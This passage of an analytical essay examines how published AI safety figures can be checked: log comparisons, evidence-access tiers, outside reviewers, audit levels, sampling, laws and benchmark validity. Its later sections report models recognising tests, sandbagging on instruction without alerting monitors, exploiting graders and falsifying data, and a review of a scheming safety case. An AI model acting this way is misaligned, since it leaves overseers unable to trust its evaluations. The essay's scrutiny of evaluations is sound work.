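- **Receipted without an observation:** there is a receipt, but the database recorded no matching activity.
- **Excluded:** a rule stated in advance removes the item from the comparison.
- **Indeterminate:** the evidence isn't good enough to decide.

The operator writes the rules for matching and exclusion, so the draft requires the report to disclose every exclusion. It also forbids reporting an undecided item as a match. In a comparison of test logs, a developer who excluded the extra 4,000 requests as "debugging" would have to disclose that exclusion.

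Small technical faults can look like cheating. If the gateway and database clocks differ by a few seconds, a receipt may seem to fall outside the period under review, so the activity it covers appears to have no receipt. Doğru reports a case where the difference was three seconds. The draft treats such items as undecided. If a counter resets or goes backwards during the period, the whole comparison fails, so nobody can hide activity by clearing the counter. An unexplained item shows that evidence is missing but doesn't prove that anyone intended to deceive.

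These counts are much less useful if one organisation controls both sets of records, because it can hide the same activity in both. AI developers often run both the tests and the servers. A count would be more independent if it came from a cloud company that hosts the model or from an outside tester that sends the requests itself, though the tester could count only its own runs.

A developer can also keep a test out of the count by copying the weights to a machine outside the counted servers and running the test there. A complete count would have to include every machine that could hold a copy, and only the developer knows where all the copies are.

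## Confidential evidence, outside reviewers and legal duties

Signatures and secure hardware can help show that test records are genuine, but a checker still needs permission to read them. Some records are dangerous to share. A model's correct answer to a question about growing a pathogen would help an attacker as much as a checker and would stay dangerous for years. A working attack on a piece of software, however, becomes much less dangerous once most users have installed the fix.

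Tests built from real conversations may contain users' names, illnesses or passwords, though a developer can often remove these without changing the verdict. Other records reveal trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may restrict which foreign nationals can see certain information. Developers also keep test questions private so that later models can't train on them, but they could publish the questions after retiring the test.

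These are mostly reasons to withhold requests and outputs. The developer could still publish the verdicts, so confidentiality hinders rescoring the outputs or rerunning the test much more than it hinders recomputing the figure.

### Matching the claim to the access

In May 2026 Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford proposed rules for safety claims in papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They describe an "evidential inversion", in which the least consequential claims are the easiest for outsiders to check. A paper on image recognition usually comes with its code, model and test set, while a conclusion that a powerful model poses little risk to society may come with no traceable method.

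The rules would cover claims that a model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or ready for release. They would cover a plain test score only if the paper used it to support such a conclusion. They would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and to smaller models if the paper reports any test of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or self-replication.

Authors would submit a claim inventory, which lists each safety claim with:

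- its scope
- the material needed to evaluate it
- the level of disclosure requested
- any uncertainty caused by limited access or by differences between the test and real use

The scope statement has to identify the version tested, the test environment and the parts of the system that were present, such as filters or human review. For the invented 98.8%, it would have to mention that the filters were off.

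Each claim then goes into one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | Who can inspect the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | An approved panel or auditor | Strong conclusions, with stated limits |
| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | Nobody outside | Background only |

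Authors could mention a restricted claim, but couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate. Reviewers would check the authors' choice of tier, and the confidential panel could move a claim to the public tier if its evidence wasn't sensitive.

The panel would have five to seven members, who would read the evidence in a secure environment run by a host such as a national AI safety institute. They couldn't make local copies, and the host would log their access. For each paper they would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claims. One reviewer could replace the panel if the material was confidential but not hazardous. The first trial would cover at most five papers and take an estimated 200 to 300 hours of panel time.

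Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. Its main claim, that the model stays below a threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, is based on 2,400 secret prompts and is classed as controlled. Anyone can check the second claim, that the refusal rate on a public test was 71% before safety training and 94% after. The third claim, that 90 days of monitoring showed no escalation in incidents, is restricted and serves only as context.

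The invented panel finds the main claim "adequately supported" but lists three caveats. One is that the automated grader disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the paper didn't include this error in its threshold calculation. At that rate, about 192 of the 2,400 verdicts could be wrong. Whether those errors would change the result depends on how close the model came to the threshold, which isn't in the example. A real panel should recalculate the result with the grader's errors included before it calls the claim adequately supported.

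### Claude Mythos Preview

The proposal's main real example is Anthropic's April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview, which came with a technical report and an updated risk assessment. AISI and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a British research group, published their own evaluations. But outsiders still couldn't reproduce the safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted key sections of the risk assessment and its capability tests relied substantially on internal methods.

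Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this case because they regard it as the most cooperative disclosure that can currently be observed. If outsiders can't reproduce the claims here, they probably can't reproduce those in less open releases either. That seems right, but the argument gives little weight to the independent evaluations. AISI could produce its own evidence about the model's hacking ability without reproducing any of Anthropic's figures.

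The example also shows a weakness in the proposal. Anthropic published these documents itself, so a NeurIPS rule would not have applied to them. Critics could reasonably object that developers don't need a conference's approval to influence governments. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers do submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS, because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a company report lacks. This may be true of research papers, but people rely on system cards even though developers release them without peer review.

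The paper's replies to other objections are stronger. One objection is that sensitive information can't be released. The paper replies that only the public tier requires release. Medical ethics boards already review patients' data in confidence, and security teams examine software flaws before anyone publishes them. Some critics fear that strict rules would drive companies away from the conference. The paper answers that companies already combine public reports, redactions and trusted reviewers, and that they should narrow any claim that is too secret even for confidential review.

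Another objection is that a reproducible test may still be a poor guide to real use, because the test prompts don't match how users and attackers behave. The scope statement shows readers where that uncertainty comes from, though it doesn't remove it.

The hardest objection to answer is that the panel could leak secrets or become too close to the companies. Members would have to withdraw from a case if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or received money from the authors' organisation in the past two years. The main text limits membership to unaffiliated academics and staff of government institutes, but an appendix also admits researchers from evaluators such as METR, which depends on developers for access to unreleased models. Leaks are also a practical concern. METR's *Updates* page records that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026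 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Developers could use the tiers in system cards without waiting for NeurIPS. A card could label each figure "public", "controlled" or "restricted" and name whoever inspected the evidence.

### What outside reviewers receive now

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is already close to the controlled tier. When METR reviewed a pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted version.

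METR has criticised the reports despite having private access. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

The most useful example for anyone checking a figure came in November. In its public risk report from August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator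 implied a factor of 1.97.

The public sentence was literally consistent with that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But most readers would probably picture something further from 2, and they had no number to correct that impression. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

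The public can't check METR's own conclusions much more easily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. So readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

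Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason has some merit, because faster development elsewhere could increase the risks METR was studying. But Anthropic benefits commercially from the redactions and also decides whether safety requires them.

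In October 2026 Anthropic began giving some METR staff access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six of them have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

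Anthropic also has two lower levels of access. Reviewers at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio was at this level when it began reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Reviewers at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. A favourable review from the lowest level is weaker evidence because the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

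For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Government institutes such as AISI also produce new evidence by testing unreleased models, but they would need the developer's records to check a figure the developer had already published.

Outside testers often have little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days to test Astra before its release, but SecureBio got only four. AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work, so its results cover less than a full assessment would have.

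### Four levels of audit

"Independently reviewed" can describe anything from a few days of testing to years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an audit can establish. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | Estimated cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several model versions and limited private information, for weeks or a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
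| AAL-2 | Samples of training and test logs, internal safety documents and staff interviews, for months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | All models, detailed logs and any company decision, for several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, secure hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

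At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests and otherwise accepts most of what the company tells it. An auditor could give a favourable opinion at this level without seeing the records behind the invented 98.8%.

AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors repeat some of the company's own tests. They would also compare the audited model with the one on sale and look for cherry-picked results. In the paper's example conclusion for this level, the auditor "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations", but the method requires reproducing only a sample of them. An auditor should say which evaluations they reproduced, or readers may assume the auditor checked every figure in the card.

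Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought both might become possible during 2027 with heavy investment.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, not just one product. Auditors who examine only the public chatbot may correctly find it well controlled but miss a riskier internal version with fewer filters. To protect secrets, auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored computers. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would treat the refusal as evidence against the claim, as financial auditors can.

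OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has also tried running tests in secure hardware with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

### What a random sample can find

Auditors who read only a sample of the logs can miss false records. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 records in the invented example are false because someone replaced unsafe outputs with harmless ones before the developer signed the log. An auditor picks 100 records at random and recognises any false one on sight.

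The chance that the first record is genuine is 990 in 1,000. If it is, 989 of the remaining 999 are genuine, and so on. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (990/1000 × 989/999 × … × 891/901) ≈ 0.65

or about 65%. The auditor would miss all ten about a third of the time. To raise the chance of finding one to 95%, the auditor would have to read 258 records.

A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if all 100 sampled records are genuine, as many as 28 of the full 1,000 could be false at the 95% confidence level. If all 28 concealed unsafe outputs, the true safe rate would be 96.0% rather than 98.8%.

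As with spot checks of a model's calculations, the auditor has to choose the records after the developer has committed to the full set. Random selection isn't always best. If the auditor suspects that any false records are among the 100 requests about weapons, reading all of those would find every false record in that group, for the same amount of work as reading 100 records chosen at random.

The 65% figure also depends on the auditor being able to recognise a false record. An invented refusal looks just like a real one, so the auditor may need to rerun the request or check an attestation. Finding even one false record should lead to a check of the whole log, because the sample can't show how many others there are.

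### Who pays the reviewers

Reviewers depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, directly for embedded evaluation. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments.

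NPR points out that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to companies. A critical report could therefore harm that business. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September 2026 asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture appears not to meet that condition.

The letter also opposes AI companies owning or controlling evaluators, and any payment that depends on the findings. It would allow a developer to pay a fixed fee, although an evaluator might still soften its report to win the next contract. Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment by the audited company at AAL-3. At AAL-2 they would rely on limits such as varied clients and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and AI companies.

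METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models. METR says such benefits encourage a cordial relationship with the companies. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026, so it should be able to refuse a developer's money, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer says no. Critics have also questioned its independence because of personal ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

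The companies also choose their reviewers and negotiate what those reviewers may publish. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication to protect trade secrets, before Anthropic became more flexible. Even a wealthy and well-intentioned evaluator has to consider whether it will be invited back after a harsh report.

Employees may worry about talking to reviewers too. OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Auditors who rely on interviews will learn less if staff are afraid to speak, so an audit agreement should say what employees may tell them.

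### What laws and voluntary commitments require

The main European, Californian and New York rules and the White House accord all call for developers to disclose or monitor some aspect of safety, but none requires them to link a published figure to records from which someone else can recompute it.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses serious risks to society, including how they ran and scored their tests. They also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples help an official understand a test, but they are a poor check on its accuracy. In the invented log with 10 false records, five random samples would include a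 false one only about 5% of the time.

Signatories must keep their documentation for at least ten years. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based mainly on the Code, includes reproducibility among its standards for tests. It also commits the developer to giving outside evaluators access to the most capable versions of a model, including versions with minimal safeguards. The developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already judged safe enough. The full model report goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

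California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer could follow this rule by keeping an unredacted report with the figure "98.8%" while deleting the thousand verdicts needed to check it. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably include an honest counting mistake.

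The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Questions about funding, access and reporting remain open, according to CNBC, so a company could plausibly keep the pledge without showing any test logs to the reviewer it hires.

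New York's lawmakers came closer to requiring checkable records. The version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that made it more like California's law, and those amendments appear to have removed the replication requirement. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

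## What a correct figure does and does not show about safety

Using a safety figure to justify releasing a model takes three inferences: that the figure was calculated correctly, that the test is valid (it measures the property the claim is about), and that the result is good enough for the way people will use the model. Even if a law forced developers to hand over every test record, the records would settle only the first inference, though they would help with the second. The third also depends on facts outside the test and on how much risk is acceptable.

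### A bias score that passes only the first check

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports results on BBQ, a test of social bias. Each item describes people from different social groups and asks a question about them. Sometimes the text contains the answer, and sometimes the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that relies on stereotypes will get some items wrong. If a checker recounts the answers and gets exactly the accuracy that OpenAI published, the first inference holds.

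It is doubtful that a correct accuracy figure on BBQ, a bias benchmark, shows how biased a model is. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A high BBQ score may therefore reflect careful reading rather than less bias.

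Accuracy can also fall without any increase in bias. On a standard bias test, recent Claude models became less accurate on questions that the text answers, falling from 88% to 81% and then to 72% for Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8's bias score stayed close to zero, because nearly all its mistakes were answers saying that it couldn't tell.

A good score on BBQ wouldn't show that a model is fair, even if BBQ were a good test of bias. Researchers who adapted it for Korea had to add questions about Korean stereotypes, so a good score on the original doesn't show that a model is fair to Koreans. Calling a model fair also requires deciding how much bias is too much. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues found in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* that the GPT-5 system card names BBQ and gives the raw results but never defines fairness.

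Desai and colleagues found that safety tests with the same label often ranked models quite differently, perhaps because their designers meant different things by "bias" or "refusal". Such disagreement doesn't prove that any of the tests is bad, but a reader who sees only the label can't tell what the designers meant by it.

### One score for several behaviours

A refusal score can have a similar problem. Stanford's HELM project reports one score per model on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether that score measures a single tendency to refuse. They had results for 81 models on 398 requests: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 with more context, and 100 for copyrighted text.

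If a single tendency explained the results, one number per model should predict them well. The team used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the chance that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's tendency to refuse, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the item separates models, and σ converts the result to a probability. The team then gave each model three values of θ, one for each kind of request, and tested both versions on responses they had held back.

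On log-loss, where lower is better and a coin flip gets 0.693, the predictions from the best version with one θ scored 0.322 and those from the version with three scored 0.258. A single number therefore loses information about how models differ. The 81 models are a small sample, though, and many are related, so other models might show a different pattern.

Two hypothetical models could both pass 298 of 398 items, or 74.9%, if one refused everything except the 100 copyright requests and the other refused everything except 100 of the direct harmful requests. Most people would much rather release the first.

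Weak test design is common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks and found problems that undermine claims based on them. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, choosing items because they are easy to get.

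### What a perfect score can rule out

Even a valid test may be too small for the claim. If a model gives unsafe outputs at rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this to compare a worrying rate, *p*ᵤ, with an acceptable one, *p*ₛ:

Λ = ((1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ))ⁿ

After a clean result, the odds that the model has the worrying rate are Λ times what they were before. If Λ is 0.1, those odds fall by a factor of ten. The table applies the formula to a test of 1,000 requests with no unsafe outputs, with the acceptable rate set at half the worrying rate.

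| Worrying rate | Fall in the odds after 1,000 clean results | Clean results needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Factor of 154 | About 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Factor of 1.6 | About 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Factor of 1.05 | About 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Factor of 1.005 | About 460,000 |

A thousand clean results therefore provide strong evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. This calculation also favors the developer, because it assumes that the requests resemble real use and that the model hasn't just learned to pass this test.

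An attempt by a skilled attacker can provide much more evidence than an ordinary prompt. If an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign reduces the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. With a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000, the same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts. But those percentages are invented, and a developer would struggle to estimate the real ones.

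### Do developers explain why their results imply safety?

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that the companies' published test results mostly don't show that their models are safe. The models did well on tests of dangerous abilities, and the companies then said they weren't too dangerous without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or substantially beat the expert baseline on three of its four biology tests. OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain how it knew they couldn't already do so.

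His second complaint was that testers often failed to get the best performance from a model. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 on the same tasks. Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable, so weak testing may not explain the whole gap. Google DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts, and a checker could have recomputed either number exactly.

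Stein-Perlman wanted developers to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. The 2026 cards partly do this. In the Astra card, OpenAI accepts that the model has reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI now has to show that its safeguards and the model's own restraint are good enough, instead of explaining why a strong hacking score is harmless.

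OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the material in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it less likely that memorization explains the original score.

Anthropic's explanation often relies on comparing a model with an earlier one. It reasons that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new worrying alignment properties. Its case for Opus 4.8 similarly relied on the model not advancing beyond Mythos Preview.

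This answers part of Stein-Perlman's complaint, since readers can see the reasoning and object to it. The reasoning holds only if the earlier assessment was right and the new model is no more dangerous in any way that matters. The second condition is stricter than being no more capable overall. For example, Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons, although Anthropic discounted those results.

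A developer can also make the right decision for inadequate reasons. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought the process behind it was breaking down and might not get the next major decision right.

### When a model recognises a test

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way during the test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, in which case the published failure rate is too low. It may also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, and then a low score doesn't show that the ability is missing. Either can happen even when the records are genuine and the arithmetic is correct.

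The main reason to doubt the alignment results in recent cards is that models may recognize when they are being tested. Astra's rate of falsifying data in Apollo's test was 0.17%, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting. OpenAI reports Apollo's view that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates aren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

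Suppose Astra never falsified data when it recognised the test. Its falsification rate in the remaining runs would then be 0.34% if it recognised the test in half of the runs, and 17% if it recognised it in 99% of them. We can't tell from the written reasoning which is closer, because a model may recognise a test without writing so. It may also mention the test and then behave as it would have anyway.

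When OpenAI replayed past coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. So awareness that the models expressed in their reasoning probably doesn't explain the improvement.

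A model's unspoken awareness of being tested might still affect its results. In its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says that awareness of being tested or graded is significant and "not always verbalized". When it examined the internal workings of Opus 4.8 during training, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled episodes, though much of this may have been harmless. In about 0.5% of episodes, it found signs that the model was adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader. Similar signs appeared in the model's written reasoning in only roughly 0.1% of episodes.

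Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI isn't sure how to interpret Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks because Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the test would be much weaker evidence of danger. However, AISI points out that other developers' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before causing security incidents.

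Sandbagging is most serious for claims that a model can't do something. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on tests when instructed to, without triggering alerts from its monitors. This doesn't show that the model underperforms unprompted, but it means that a lack of alerts is weak evidence that the model tried its best.

### Writing down the assumptions

A safety case is meant to connect figures like these to a conclusion. For the invented 98.8%, the argument might be that the model refuses nearly all harmful requests, that the test requests resemble those of real attackers, that filters stop most of what gets through, and that the remaining harm is tolerable. The figure supports only the first claim. Writing down the others lets a reviewer check the evidence for each.

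Sometimes a correct figure is too weak to support even the step of the argument that uses it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a system in which a person and an AI evaluate bids for contracts together. Across 200 made-up cases, their decisions were inconsistent 0.2% less often than those of two people. The paper concludes that the new system is no worse and slightly better, but 0.2% of 200 cases is less than one case. The argument also depends on consistency being a good stand-in for safety, although two evaluators can consistently make the same mistake.

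System cards rarely set out their arguments this explicitly, so Khuu and colleagues tried to reconstruct OpenAI's arguments from the GPT-5 card. Two researchers identified claims and inferred the requirement each was meant to satisfy, and a third expert helped resolve disagreements. They found 74 claims and 22 implicit requirements, such as "GPT-5 shall be fair".

Support was very uneven. The requirement on chemical and biological capabilities had 29 supporting claims, while fairness and multilingual support had one each. For emotional dependence on the model, the researchers found only an intention to do more research. In their diagram of the chemical and biological argument, half of the evidence concerned safeguards. The chemistry part had little else besides a single threshold assessment, while the biology part also drew on three other lines of argument.

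These counts don't measure how strong the evidence is, since one good experiment can be stronger evidence than ten weak ones. The researchers, not OpenAI, worded the requirements, and the study covers only one card. Still, the diagram shows a reviewer where to look first. If the safeguards failed, the argument about chemistry would lose most of its support.

Google DeepMind has published an actual safety case, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. There are two premises:

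1. To cause severe harm this way inside the company, a model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the test results support only the second. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined both premises in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, with little involvement from Google DeepMind.

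The reviewers found that the first premise was supported mainly by an analogy with human employees, whom ordinary oversight supposedly prevents from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally skilled. They offered two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 faulty trading software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

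CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital, whose loss falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm (losses above $1 billion or heavy casualties). Both events show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, which is enough to put the first premise in doubt. Because both were accidents, they don't show how easily someone could cause such damage on purpose.

For the second premise, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about the tasks Google DeepMind had designed. They found only weak support for the claim that the model lacked these abilities in actual use, partly because nothing ruled out sandbagging. They also couldn't tell what counted as severe harm, which tools the assessed system included, or whether the case had influenced the release decision. If the case was only a research exercise, they may have held it to stricter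 standards than it was meant to meet.

### Could checkable figures make matters worse?

Reuel and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation. A label marking a figure as recomputed could mislead in the same way. Many readers would take "independently confirmed: 98.8%" to mean that someone had confirmed the model was safe.

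Checkable figures could also lead developers to focus on whatever is easiest to count. A developer can prepare a checkable refusal rate in an afternoon, but it is much harder to measure whether users become emotionally dependent on a model over several months. If regulators and journalists give credit only for figures that can be recomputed, companies have a reason to report more refusal rates and do fewer difficult studies.

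Open records help outsiders find bad tests. Stewart and colleagues could question the HarmBench score because HELM publishes results for each item. They could not have seen from the averages alone that models differ by type of request. Barrett and colleagues could challenge Google DeepMind's premises only because the company had published them. Outsiders cannot do the same for Astra's private tests without OpenAI's permission.

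This reply depends on someone examining the evidence, and it can be a long time before anyone does. HELM had been reporting the HarmBench score for about two years before this audit appeared. When the evidence is restricted, only a few approved reviewers can look for such problems, and they will miss them if they only have time to check the arithmetic.

A correct figure can therefore still give false confidence, but withholding the records wouldn't reduce that risk. HarmBench would have mixed the same behaviours together if its results had been secret, and fewer people could have found out. It would be more useful to print a short claim contract beside each figure, like the one for SimpleAudit, and to state what result would have counted against the claim.
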